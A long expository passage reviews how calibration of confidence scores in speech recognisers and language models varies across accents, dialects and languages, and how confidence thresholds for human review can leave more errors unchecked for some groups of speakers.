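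### Indonesian regional languages

Jev was also tested on languages such as Javanese, Balinese and Buginese, which are not dialects of Indonesian. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) had it label sentences from three collections by sentiment or emotion. Native speakers had translated the same Indonesian sentences into each regional language, so the content didn't differ.

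Jev was less accurate in the regional languages, especially those least similar to Indonesian. Giving it the Indonesian version instead raised its accuracy by as much as 37 points. On average, its ECE was no higher in the regional languages, although Fadli and colleagues had predicted it would be. Jev's confidence must have fallen roughly in line with its accuracy, as Llama's did in Grimbly's study.

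Fadli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Jev became worse at ranking its own errors. They measured this by accepting answers one at a time, from the most confident to the least, and averaging the error rate at each step. This average rose in all three collections. But it also rises when a model makes more errors, even if its ranking is no worse. If answers were ranked at random, the average would be about 0.20 for a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.40 for one that is wrong 40% of the time, though AUROC would be 0.5 for both. The result does mean that someone who accepts Jev's most confident answers will usually accept more errors in a regional language than in Indonesian, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from worse ranking.

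The stable ECE does not necessarily conflict with an earlier audit that Fadli and colleagues cite, which found about three times as much calibration error in Russian as in English. That audit compared Russian with English, while Fadli and colleagues compared the regional languages with Indonesian. TypeSafe's documentation describes Jev as tuned mainly on English. If Jev is less well calibrated in Indonesian than in English, it could be equally well calibrated in Indonesian and Javanese and still serve speakers of both worse than English speakers.

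## Why does confidence mislead more for some speakers?

A system might be more overconfident about some speakers than others for at least five reasons, and several can apply to the same system. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and much of it concerns errors rather than confidence.

### Confidence on unfamiliar input

A neural network can be confident about input that is unlike anything in its training data, partly because the softmax function depends only on the differences between scores. If three candidate words score 7, 4 and 3, the first gets a probability of 0.94. If they score −3, −6 and −7, because none of them fits the sound well, the first still gets 0.94.

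*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* shows how severe this can become when the unfamiliar element is noise. The researchers took 400 recorded sentences, added noise with the rhythm and frequencies of speech but no words, and ran them through a medium-sized version of Whisper. The last column of the table gives the share of tokens that Whisper got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.7.

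| Power of the noise, relative to the speech | ECE | Wrong at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 times | 0.041 | 5.0% |
| 0.3 to 1 times | 0.036 | 5.0% |
| 1 to 3 times | 0.038 | 5.1% |
| 3 to 10 times | 0.057 | 8.1% |
| 10 to 32 times | 0.112 | 12.7% |
| 32 to 63 times | 0.240 | 22.4% |

In heavy noise, roughly 10% to 20% of tokens were confident errors. The true figures may be higher because the researchers first removed transcripts that Whisper had obviously made up.

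But the middle of the table suggests that unfamiliar input does not always cause overconfidence. Word error rate began to climb steeply once the noise was louder than the speech, while ECE stayed low until the noise was several times as powerful. Between those two levels, Whisper's confidence fell about as fast as its accuracy. Few accents can make speech as hard to recognise as noise 30 times as powerful as the speech, so if accents acted like noise, they would probably do little harm to calibration.

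The analogy with noise is limited, because noise hides sounds, which tends to spread probability over many words, while an accent can replace one clear sound with another. Many people in the southern United States pronounce "pen" the way others pronounce "pin". A recogniser trained mostly on other speakers may therefore output "pin" with high confidence, even from a perfect recording. Accents could thus cause overconfidence at error rates where noise doesn't.

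Some evidence also suggests that unfamiliarity lowers confidence. *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (Liang, 2026) found that Whisper gave its chosen tokens lower probabilities in languages for which it had less training data. Its error rates were also higher in those languages, so confidence fell when accuracy did, but this doesn't show that it fell enough. The paper also compared languages, not accents. To rule out this cause for accents, a study would have to show that confidence falls as much as accuracy when people with different accents read the same text in the same conditions.

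### Voices that seem too similar

In speaker verification, the problem may be that people with an unfamiliar accent get likelihood ratios that are all too high. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a fraction p of the speakers in the training data have a certain accent. Two recordings of one person will both have the accent with probability p, and two recordings of different people will both have it with probability p². A shared accent therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by

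p / p² = 1 / p

If half the speakers have the accent, this factor is 2. If only 1 in 100 do, it is 100.

Both factors are right when the two people could be anyone in the training population. They are wrong when the people being compared already share an accent, as in Estevez and Ferrer's trials, because the shared accent is then not evidence and the correct factor is 1. The likelihood ratios are therefore too high by a factor of 2 for the common accent and 100 for the rare one. This does not change how well the system ranks comparisons within each accent.

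No real system calculates this factor explicitly. But a network that learns to tell speakers apart can use accent as a shortcut, and it will then give similar embeddings to people who share a rare accent. This fits Estevez and Ferrer's finding that balancing the training data removed most of the miscalibration for accents in that data but didn't help with an accent left out of it. This explanation would be less plausible if two different speakers with an accent the system handles poorly had embeddings no more alike than those of two different speakers with a common accent.

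In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) weakened the accent information inside wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that turns sound directly into letters, but this didn't reduce errors or narrow the gap between accents. Eight directions in the network's internal representation were enough to identify a speaker's accent 96% of the time. When Parekh halved the signal along them, the average word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. With only 100 recordings per accent, these increases may be noise. The features that distinguish accents probably also help to distinguish words. Parekh didn't measure confidence, and the same method might work differently in speaker verification.

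### An expectation of standard wording

A speech recogniser chooses words using both the sound and patterns in which words usually go together. Older recognisers get these patterns from a separate language model. In newer ones, the decoder (the part that writes the transcript) learns them during training. If the patterns come from standard English, the recogniser can wrongly transcribe a dialect sentence as a fluent standard English one.

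Speakers of African American English use "be" for things that happen regularly. "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. Suppose the sound favours "I be" over "I'll be" by 3 to 1, but the recogniser's training makes "I'll be" 50 times as likely in that position. The combined odds are 50 to 3 for "I'll be", so the recogniser outputs it with 94% confidence. If this speaker uses the two forms equally often, its confidence should be only 25%.

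Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested two recognisers on 376 examples of this habitual "be" and 2,974 examples of other uses of "be", all from CORAAL. The word sounds the same in both uses, which makes this a good test of grammar. They counted a "be" as right only if the transcript preserved its grammatical role. Google's recogniser got 71.6% of the other uses right but only 32.7% of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, got 39.2% and 8.0% right. Both recognisers also made more errors on the words around a habitual "be".

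If expectations about wording cause these errors, more context could make them worse. When Google's recogniser received the speaker's whole turn instead of a single utterance, its accuracy fell to 28.5% on habitual "be" but rose to 76.9% on other uses of the word. DeepSpeech, however, improved on both.

A later study, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), found a similar problem with sentences such as "She happy", where standard English needs "is". Across five recognisers run on CORAAL, word error rates were 9.7 to 13.6 points higher for utterances with a missing "is" or "are" than for those that contained the verb. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", raised the utterance's error rate by at most about three points.

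Two of the five recognisers were versions of wav2vec 2.0 that ran without a language model, and the missing verb raised their error rates by 11.1 and 13.0 points. The effect therefore doesn't require a separate language model, although a network can also learn which wording to expect from its training transcripts. Mojarad and Tang didn't check what the recognisers output where the verb was missing. If the recognisers inserted "is", each inserted word would have its own confidence score, which could be high. If they garbled the neighbouring words, the cause may be something else.

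Changing the language model changes the errors. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) ran wav2vec 2.0 with and without a language model trained on interviews from CORAAL. With the language model, errors on words ending in "-ing" or a consonant cluster fell from 12,734 to 8,283. The improvement is exaggerated because the language model's training text included the transcripts of the test recordings. Mojarad and Tang also didn't test a language model trained on standard English, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model makes recognition worse.

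Recognisers don't always standardise grammar. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) reports that Whisper kept many of the grammatical constructions that distinguish German dialects from the standard language. It did much worse on vocabulary, getting 63% of dialect-specific words wrong.

### Do stronger language models make it worse?

Some recent recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. Such a model has learned from huge amounts of written text, so it could be more biased towards standard wording. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared wav2vec 2.0, three sizes of Whisper and five recognisers with large language models as decoders. They concluded that these decoders do not widen racial gaps.

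This conclusion depends on the measure. Ginjala and colleagues divided the word error rate of the worst-served ethnic group by that of the best-served one. The ratio was between 3.13 and 4.04 for the Whisper models, and as low as 2.28 for the recognisers with large language models. But the best-served group was often Asian speakers, so these ratios often don't compare Black and white speakers directly, as the table does.

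| Recogniser | Source of expectations about wording | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | No language model | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points |
| Whisper small | Decoder trained on transcripts | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points |
| Whisper large-v3 | Decoder trained on transcripts | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points |
| Granite 8B | Large language model | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points |
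| Qwen3 1.7B | Large language model | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points |

Qwen3 made fewer errors than Whisper large-v3 for both groups, but white speakers benefited far more. The gap doesn't vary simply with decoder type, and the recognisers were also trained on different data.

Everyone in this test read the same sentences aloud, so the recordings contained no dialect grammar. We can therefore learn little from the results about whether a large language model would turn "I be" into "I'll be".

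Whisper did invent fluent text on another of the benchmark's sets of recordings, which contained Indian-accented speech. For every 100 words in the reference transcripts, Whisper small inserted 3.2 words that nobody had said, Whisper medium inserted 1.5, and Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6. All five recognisers with large language models inserted fewer than 3.1. For US speakers, Whisper large-v3 inserted only about one word per 100. In one case, the speaker said "grow sea monkeys" and Whisper wrote "go and see what happens".

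Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 words in the 511 Indian-accented recordings, and 43% of them came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. One loop can add dozens of words, so a few recordings may account for much of the high rate. Loops also probably cause overconfidence, because each repetition makes the next one more predictable from the preceding text. Ginjala and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so the link to overconfidence is a guess.

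Inserting silence into recordings tests what happens when the decoder has less sound to work with. When the added silence equaled a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper small's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its earlier level, while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. With longer silences, most of this difference disappeared. For Whisper large-v3, the longest silences reduced the error rate for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% and raised it for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. Decoders can evidently invent text for one accent and not another, but which accent is affected depends on the model and the recording.

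### One recalibration curve for everyone

Developers often correct confidence scores with a single curve, f, that replaces each raw confidence c with a new value f(c). They choose the curve with the lowest average loss on a set of test outputs, where the loss might be cross-entropy or the Brier score. If w_g is group g's share of the outputs and L_g(f) is its average loss, the pooled loss is

L(f) = Σ w_g × L_g(f)

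A group that supplies 5% of the outputs therefore has 5% of the weight. Now consider only the outputs with one raw confidence, c. Let w_g(c) be group g's share of them and a_g(c) the share of that group's outputs that are right. For both kinds of loss, the best value of the curve is the accuracy of all the groups together:

f(c) = Σ w_g(c) × a_g(c)

With two groups, A and B, subtracting each group's own accuracy gives the overconfidence that remains:

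group A: −w_B(c) × (a_A(c) − a_B(c))

group B: w_A(c) × (a_A(c) − a_B(c))

The next table uses the two invented groups from the first section, whose outputs are right 92% and 72% of the time, now with a raw confidence of 0.97.

| Group B's share of the outputs | Corrected confidence | Error for group A | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | −1 point | +19 points |
| 25% | 0.87 | −5 points | +15 points |
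| 50% | 0.82 | −10 points | +10 points |

The calibration gap is still 20 points in every row after the correction. Giving group B more weight only moves some of the error to group A. A system that also has information about the speaker's voice or the recording can learn different corrections for different groups. This may be why balancing helped in speaker verification, though it failed in Estevez and colleagues' voice disorder detector.

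In the Whisper noise study, a corrector trained only on heavy noise improved calibration in one condition but worsened it in another. It reduced ECE from 0.240 to 0.135 in the heaviest noise, but doubled it from 0.038 to 0.076 when the noise was one to three times as powerful as the speech. This happened even though the corrector used information about the sound and was more flexible than a single curve.

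Using one pooled curve for both groups explains why a calibration gap survives recalibration, but not how the gap arose. If the outputs for both groups were correct equally often at each raw confidence level, the same curve would fit both perfectly.

### Instruction tuning

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on example instructions and good answers. This *instruction tuning* trains the model to give the example answers a probability close to 1. It can raise the model's confidence in every language, even in languages where it does little to improve accuracy.

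In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three open models on data from widely used languages such as English, then tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The next table shows ECE before and after tuning on OpenHermes, one of their three instruction sets.

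| Language | Gemma 2, 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.03 → 0.31 | 0.02 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.07 |
| Arabic | 0.06 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Bengali | 0.07 → 0.37 | 0.07 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.09 |
| Amharic | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

Tuning can damage calibration, but these figures don't show that it does more damage in languages with little training data. Gemma's ECE rose by 0.28 in English and 0.12 in Amharic, while Mistral's rose in English and fell in Arabic and Bengali. Gemma's accuracy also improved more in English, by seven points compared with one point in Amharic.

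Huang and colleagues also changed the training target using *label smoothing*, which trains the model to give the example answer slightly less than full probability and spread the rest over the alternatives. On the same data, this reduced Gemma's average ECE across the 42 languages from 0.317 to 0.044 and hardly changed its accuracy. This is good evidence that the training target caused most of Gemma's overconfidence. Other kinds of further training may also affect confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which training on human feedback changed models' stated confidence, even when their performance improved.

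### Which causes have experiments tested?

Experiments support two of these explanations. Each experiment changed the suspected cause and then measured calibration for different groups. Estevez and Ferrer changed the mix of accents in the training data, which narrowed the calibration differences between accents. Huang and colleagues changed how they tuned their models. Their results show what makes language models overconfident in general, but not why they would be more overconfident in some languages than in others.

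The effect of a single recalibration curve can be derived mathematically, but researchers still need to measure whether a recogniser's outputs are right less often for some accents than for others at the same raw confidence.

The other two explanations fit the pattern but haven't been tested directly. Researchers have made Whisper overconfident by adding noise, but haven't shown the same effect by changing a speaker's accent. They have changed recognisers' language models and counted the errors, but haven't measured confidence in the wrong words. One experiment could test the effect of standard wording. Speakers of African American English would record pairs of sentences with and without a dialect feature, such as "She happy" and "She is happy". A researcher would transcribe the recordings using the same recogniser with two language models, one trained on standard text and one on dialect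 text. If training on standard text causes overconfidence, the first language model should produce confident errors more often on the dialect sentences than on the standard ones, and switching to the second should remove most of those errors.

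## What happens when a confidence threshold decides what people check?

Few organisations can afford to have people check everything a model outputs. The usual arrangement is to choose a threshold, accept every output whose confidence is at or above it, and send the rest to a person. Two figures describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of outputs accepted without a human check, and *selective error* is the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. For a threshold t,

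coverage = outputs with confidence ≥ t / all outputs

selective error = wrong outputs with confidence ≥ t / outputs with confidence ≥ t

Raising the threshold can never increase coverage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that raising it does not guarantee lower selective error, because that depends on how well confidence tracks the errors.

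The same paper works out when a human check is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that an output is right, k the cost of checking it, L the loss from an error, and r the probability that an error remains after the check. Checking is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − k / L

If an error is ten times as bad as having to make a check, and r is 2%, people should check anything with less than an 88% chance of being right. If an error is a hundred times as bad, as a wrong drug name might be, the figure rises to 97%. But q is the actual probability of being right, and the software has only the confidence score. In the first section's invented example, a score of 0.90 meant a 92% chance of being right for group A and 72% for group B. With a cut-off of 88%, people should check group B's words at that score but not group A's, yet a threshold on the score flags either both or neither.

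### Documented uses

A2I, a review service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sends human reviewers either predictions below a chosen confidence or a random sample. The trade publication AWSInsider (2020) listed speech transcription and content moderation among the tasks with ready-made workflows at launch. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*.

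Texas uses a scoring program's confidence to help decide which exam answers people score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the program scored 9.69 million written answers in reading and language arts. The program also estimated how likely each score was to match a human scorer's, and the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates went to people. The agency updated the program during the exam period and both versions flagged answers, so about 16% of answers went to people because of low confidence. Random checks and unusual answers brought the total to 28%. When a person scored an answer, that score replaced the program's.

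Texas also tests the spoken English of pupils learning the language. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) reports that a program scores these tests too, and that at least 25% of the speaking and writing assessments went to a human scorer that year.

Some services use transcripts with no documented use of confidence scores to decide what people check. Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) studied calls to a Scottish advice charity and a Scottish housing association in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*. Both organisations use transcripts to write summaries and follow up with callers. Whisper's word error rate was 33.6% on the charity's calls and 22.2% on the housing association's, against 3.6% on scripted recordings of British and Irish accents. Phone quality and casual speech probably explain part of the difference. A confidence threshold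 could help a great deal with so many errors, but only if the callers' accents don't make the scores misleading.

### Equal review and unequal errors

In another invented example, a recogniser transcribes 1,000 words from each of two groups. It gets 100 wrong for group A and 200 for group B. In each group, 160 words fall below the threshold and go to reviewers, who fix every error they see. (Real reviewers miss some.)

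| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 200 |
| Words reviewed | 160 | 160 |
| Errors fixed | 60 | 70 |
| Errors left | 40 | 130 |
| Coverage | 84% | 84% |
| Selective error | 4.8% | 15.5% |

Review has helped both groups, but group B started with twice as many errors as group A and now has 3.25 times as many. The reviewers' log omits group B's 130 remaining errors because they are all in words that nobody checked. It lists 160 words from each group, with errors in 38% of group A's and 44% of group B's. A manager reading it would conclude that both groups were getting the same attention and that the threshold was picking out doubtful words equally well for each.

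If the threshold is 0.90, the recogniser must be overconfident about group B. Every accepted word has a confidence of at least 0.90, so if the scores for group B were calibrated, at most 10% of that group's accepted words would be wrong, but 15.5% are.

Calibrated scores would have divided the reviewers' time differently. Suppose the recogniser gives each word a confidence of either 0.96 or 0.56 and is calibrated for both groups. Group A must then have 150 words at 0.56 to produce its 100 errors, and group B must have 400 to produce its 200. Reviewers who check those words fix 66 errors for group A and 176 for group B, leaving 34 and 24. The selective error is 4% for both groups, but group B gets nearly three times as much review. When one group has many more errors than another, an equal amount of review is a warning sign of miscalibration.

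To find the missed errors, somebody has to check a sample of the accepted words. In this example, 100 accepted words from each group would contain about 5 errors for group A and 15 for group B. AWS's service lets a customer send people a random share of items "regardless of inference confidence scores". Texas sends people a random sample of about a tenth of all answers, and the education agency reports how well the program did on them for each group of students. A random sample of all outputs includes some that people would have checked anyway, so an auditor has to exclude those to measure the selective error.

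Because Texas sets its cut-off as a percentile, people review roughly the same share of answers however confident the program is. If its confidence is too high for one group of students, people will see fewer of that group's answers and more of everyone else's.

### A separate threshold or more review

How to help group B depends on whether its scores are only too high or also in the wrong order.

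Suppose first that group B's confidence scores are all too high by the same amount but still rank the words well. Words just above the threshold are then nearly as likely to be wrong as words just below it. A higher threshold for group B alone might send reviewers another 240 words, of which 100 are wrong. That leaves 30 errors among 600 accepted words, or 5%, about the same as group A's 4.8%. The separate threshold solves the problem, and reviewers do more work for group B only because it has more errors to find.

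Suppose that the 130 missed errors are spread evenly over the 840 accepted words, whatever their confidence. Checking the extra 240 words then finds only about 37 of the errors, and 15.5% of the remaining 600 words are still wrong. No threshold can lower that rate, so reviewers can reduce the number of errors only by checking more words. To get group B down to 40 errors, they would have to check about 740 of its 1,000 words.

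Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a formula for the best result that any ranking could achieve. If a share a of outputs is right and coverage is c, the lowest possible selective error is

0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a

For group B, a is 0.80 and c is 0.84, which gives 4.8%, or 40 errors. With a perfect ranking, reviewing 160 words, the original number, would have been enough to bring group B level with group A.

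Rabanser and Papernot also show that rescaling confidence scores does little to bring a model closer to this ideal, because it rarely changes the order of the scores. In the badly ranked case, recalibration would correctly lower the confidence of all 840 words to about 0.85. A threshold of 0.90 would then send all of group B's words to a person, so the calibrated scores would save no work.

Ibrahim and Zaki found a similar problem across tasks when they tested the decision model Jev. On the median task, 81.5% of the labels with a confidence of at least 0.90 were right. On the task of rating empathy in peer-support conversations, only 38.3% of such labels were right, barely above the base rate of 37.1%. Someone who had chosen the threshold based on other tasks would have accepted those labels without checking them.

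### When a threshold widens an accuracy gap

The invented example shows that a threshold can widen a gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that this happens in practice. They used five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In a dataset of celebrity photos, for example, most of the blond people are women, so a model that learns to use gender as a clue to hair colour will do badly on blond men. Each group was a combination of a right answer and a clue, such as blond men. The table shows what happened to the group with the lowest accuracy as the threshold rose.

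| Collection | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird in photos | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Medical device in the picture | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | Negation words | Rose slowly |

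Average accuracy improved in all five. In MultiNLI, when the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. Both groups gained, but the worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times the other's to five times. In CelebA, the more confident the model was about a photo from the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

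Jones and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary baseline that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the invented transcription example, the baseline would leave about 57 errors for group A and 113 for group B, so the ratio would stay at 2. The real models did substantially worse than their baselines on their worst groups.

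To explain why, Jones and colleagues give each answer a *margin*, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the logarithm of the odds the model gives its answer of being right, so an even guess between two options has a margin of zero. Raising the threshold removes answers from the middle of this scale outwards. If the margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, most answers are right, and removing the middle leaves a higher share of right answers. If the curve is centred below zero, most answers are wrong, and removing the middle lowers accuracy. This fits the result for CelebA's worst group, where accuracy was below 50% before any answers were removed.

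A group can gain from the threshold and still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues prove that, if both groups are right more than half the time, the worse group can keep up with the imaginary model at every threshold only if

worse group's density at zero / other group's density at zero ≥ worse group's error rate / other group's error rate

where the density is the height of the group's margin curve. In other words, a group with twice the error rate needs at least twice as large a share of its answers among the ones the model is least sure of. The invented recogniser fails in a similar way, since group B has twice as many errors as group A but no more words below the threshold.

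This condition is closely related to calibration. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves, and 10% of one group's answers and 20% of the other's are wrong. If the curves are equally wide, the less accurate group's density at zero is only 1.6 times the other's, so that group falls behind. A bell curve on this scale is calibrated only if its mean equals its variance, so if both groups are calibrated, the less accurate group has a narrower curve. Its density at zero is then 2.4 times the other's, which meets the condition.

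None of the five collections compares groups of speakers, and Jones and colleagues chose them because models were already known to rely on misleading clues in them. Little can therefore be inferred about dialects from the size of the effect. But the mathematics applies to any two groups, and a recogniser that expects standard wording may have a similar weakness, because it relies on a pattern that holds for most speakers but not all.

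Jones and colleagues also trained models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. This made accuracy more equal across groups without a threshold, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst groups at nearly the same rate as in the imaginary model. Developers need group labels during training, but not when people use the model.

### One threshold in 51 languages

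A threshold can also disadvantage people by sending too many of their outputs to review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls deferring to people "far from a neutral fix" because models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups. A human check may also delay the answer.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured how the share of requests handled automatically varies across languages. They gave three decision models 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, as text, in each of 51 languages, and the models chose what the user wanted from 59 options. A request counted as handled automatically if the model's confidence was at least 0.90. For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English speaker would have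 got an automatic answer.

| | GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

Every other language had lower coverage than English on all three models. Selective error varied much less, so the main cost to speakers of other languages was extra deferral. Much of it was unnecessary. The share of requests that a model gets right but still sends to a person is

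accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For GPT-6 Luna this was 22% in English and 32% in Swahili.

Calibration error didn't reveal the problem on GPT-6 Luna. Its ECE in each language was within 1.8 points of its ECE in English, while its coverage was as much as 32 points lower. Both can be true because a calibrated model has to be less confident in a language where it makes more mistakes. This also makes one of Yao and colleagues' main results hard to interpret. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, it handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. A calibrated model could show the same difference, because its confidence can't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

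Yao and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each language to give a selective error of 5%, then measured coverage on new requests. Coverage in English was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average for the other languages. The separate thresholds would have removed most of the difference if the only problem had been that scores in the other languages were too low. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, the lower accuracy in those languages would have reduced coverage by only about 4 to 8 points if the models had ranked their answers perfectly. Poor ranking must therefore account for some of the gap, although equally poor ranking can reduce coverage more where accuracy is lower. In a more extreme case, Grimbly's models could safely answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

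Setting separate thresholds also requires a lot of labelled data. When Yao and colleagues picked the threshold that just met the 5% limit on one half of the data, selective error on the other half exceeded the limit about half the time. To be 90% sure that the true rate is no more than 5%, a company must check at least 45 accepted requests and find no errors, because 0.95 to the 45th power is just under 0.10. With 300 labelled requests per language, a threshold passed this kind of test in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's. For GPT-6 Luna, a threshold passed in only 18% of attempts, even with 500 requests per language. The smaller a language's share of a company's users, the harder it will be to collect that many labelled requests.

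Machine-translating the requests into English before giving them to the models raised coverage in the other languages. At the 0.90 threshold, the coverage gap on requests the models got right in both languages fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. But with separate thresholds set for 5% error, coverage in English was still 6.7 to 13.7 points higher than the average for the other languages.

All the requests in the main test were translated from English, which could have made the other versions less natural. But a smaller test used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. The models still handled the English versions more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 points among requests they got right in both versions.

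Equal coverage isn't a sufficient goal either. An older kind of classifier, trained on examples in all 51 languages, had a coverage gap of only 1.8 points on the main test. It accepted 91% of English requests, but its error rate on accepted requests reached 13.9% in one language.

### The same threshold on a different task

In Yao and colleagues' main test, the models mostly became less confident when they became less accurate, but that doesn't hold for every task. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) set confidence thresholds on English data to allow 5% errors, then applied them to other languages in two tasks. One used the same kind of voice-assistant request, and the other, XNLI, involves identifying how two sentences are logically related.

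On the assistant requests, selective error usually stayed near 5%, but coverage fell. Jev accepted 46.8% of the English requests but only 10.8% of the Swahili ones. On XNLI, selective error rose instead. For the six models that Šuppa and Kopčan could assess, it was between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French, two languages with plenty of training text. It was higher in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, where the worst of the six averaged 22.4%.

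The two tasks use different texts and translations, so the kind of question may not be the only cause of the difference. Both studies compare languages, not dialects, and nobody appears to have run the same test on dialects of one language. A company that tracked only how many items reached its reviewers would notice the extra work from the Swahili assistant requests. It could easily miss the additional errors on XNLI, because those answers scored above the threshold and skipped review.

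## Can human reviewers make up for misleading confidence?

When a recogniser's confidence is too high for one dialect, more of its errors in that dialect go unreviewed. Reviewers could make up for this by reading the whole transcript and treating the confidence scores only as a hint. But they would have to notice unflagged errors, sometimes in a dialect they don't know well.

### Marking doubtful words

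In their test of nine recognisers, Kuhn and colleagues also measured how many errors a confidence threshold would catch. For each transcript, they found the threshold that best balanced the share of errors it marked with the share of marked words that were wrong. Depending on the recogniser, these thresholds marked on average only 36% to 64% of the errors, and 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong.

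Whisper's results were typical: its confidence scores marked 54% of the wrong words, and 48% of the marked words were wrong. In a transcript with 80 wrong words, about 90 words would be marked. Of these, 43 would be wrong, and the other 37 errors would be unmarked.

These are best-case figures because Kuhn and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing which words were wrong. An editor would have to guess the threshold, and a guess that suits one product may not suit another, since the best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google.

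Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 students and researchers to correct three of Whisper's German transcripts while each recording played once. Each person corrected one transcript with no marks, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one with 13% to 21% underlined. On average, they reduced the word error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, so underlining made no detectable difference.

The underlining may still have changed which errors people corrected. In the lightly marked transcripts, the odds that someone changed an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. Since the total didn't improve, people may have fixed fewer of the other errors, although the underlined ones may have been easier to spot anyway. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which marks drew people towards some errors and away from others. If marks generally do this, they could harm speakers of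 a dialect for which the recogniser is overconfident, because more of those speakers' errors would be unmarked.

The experiment didn't test that. All participants were native German speakers correcting German transcripts, dialect didn't vary, and Whisper's word error rate was only about 6%. People who can replay a recording would probably correct more than half of the errors, with or without marks.

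### What people infer from an explanation

Chatbot users usually can't see the model's token probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's judgements with those probabilities. The researchers showed native English speakers in the United States a model's answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

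| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of token probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE of people's estimates, usual explanation | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC of token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, usual explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

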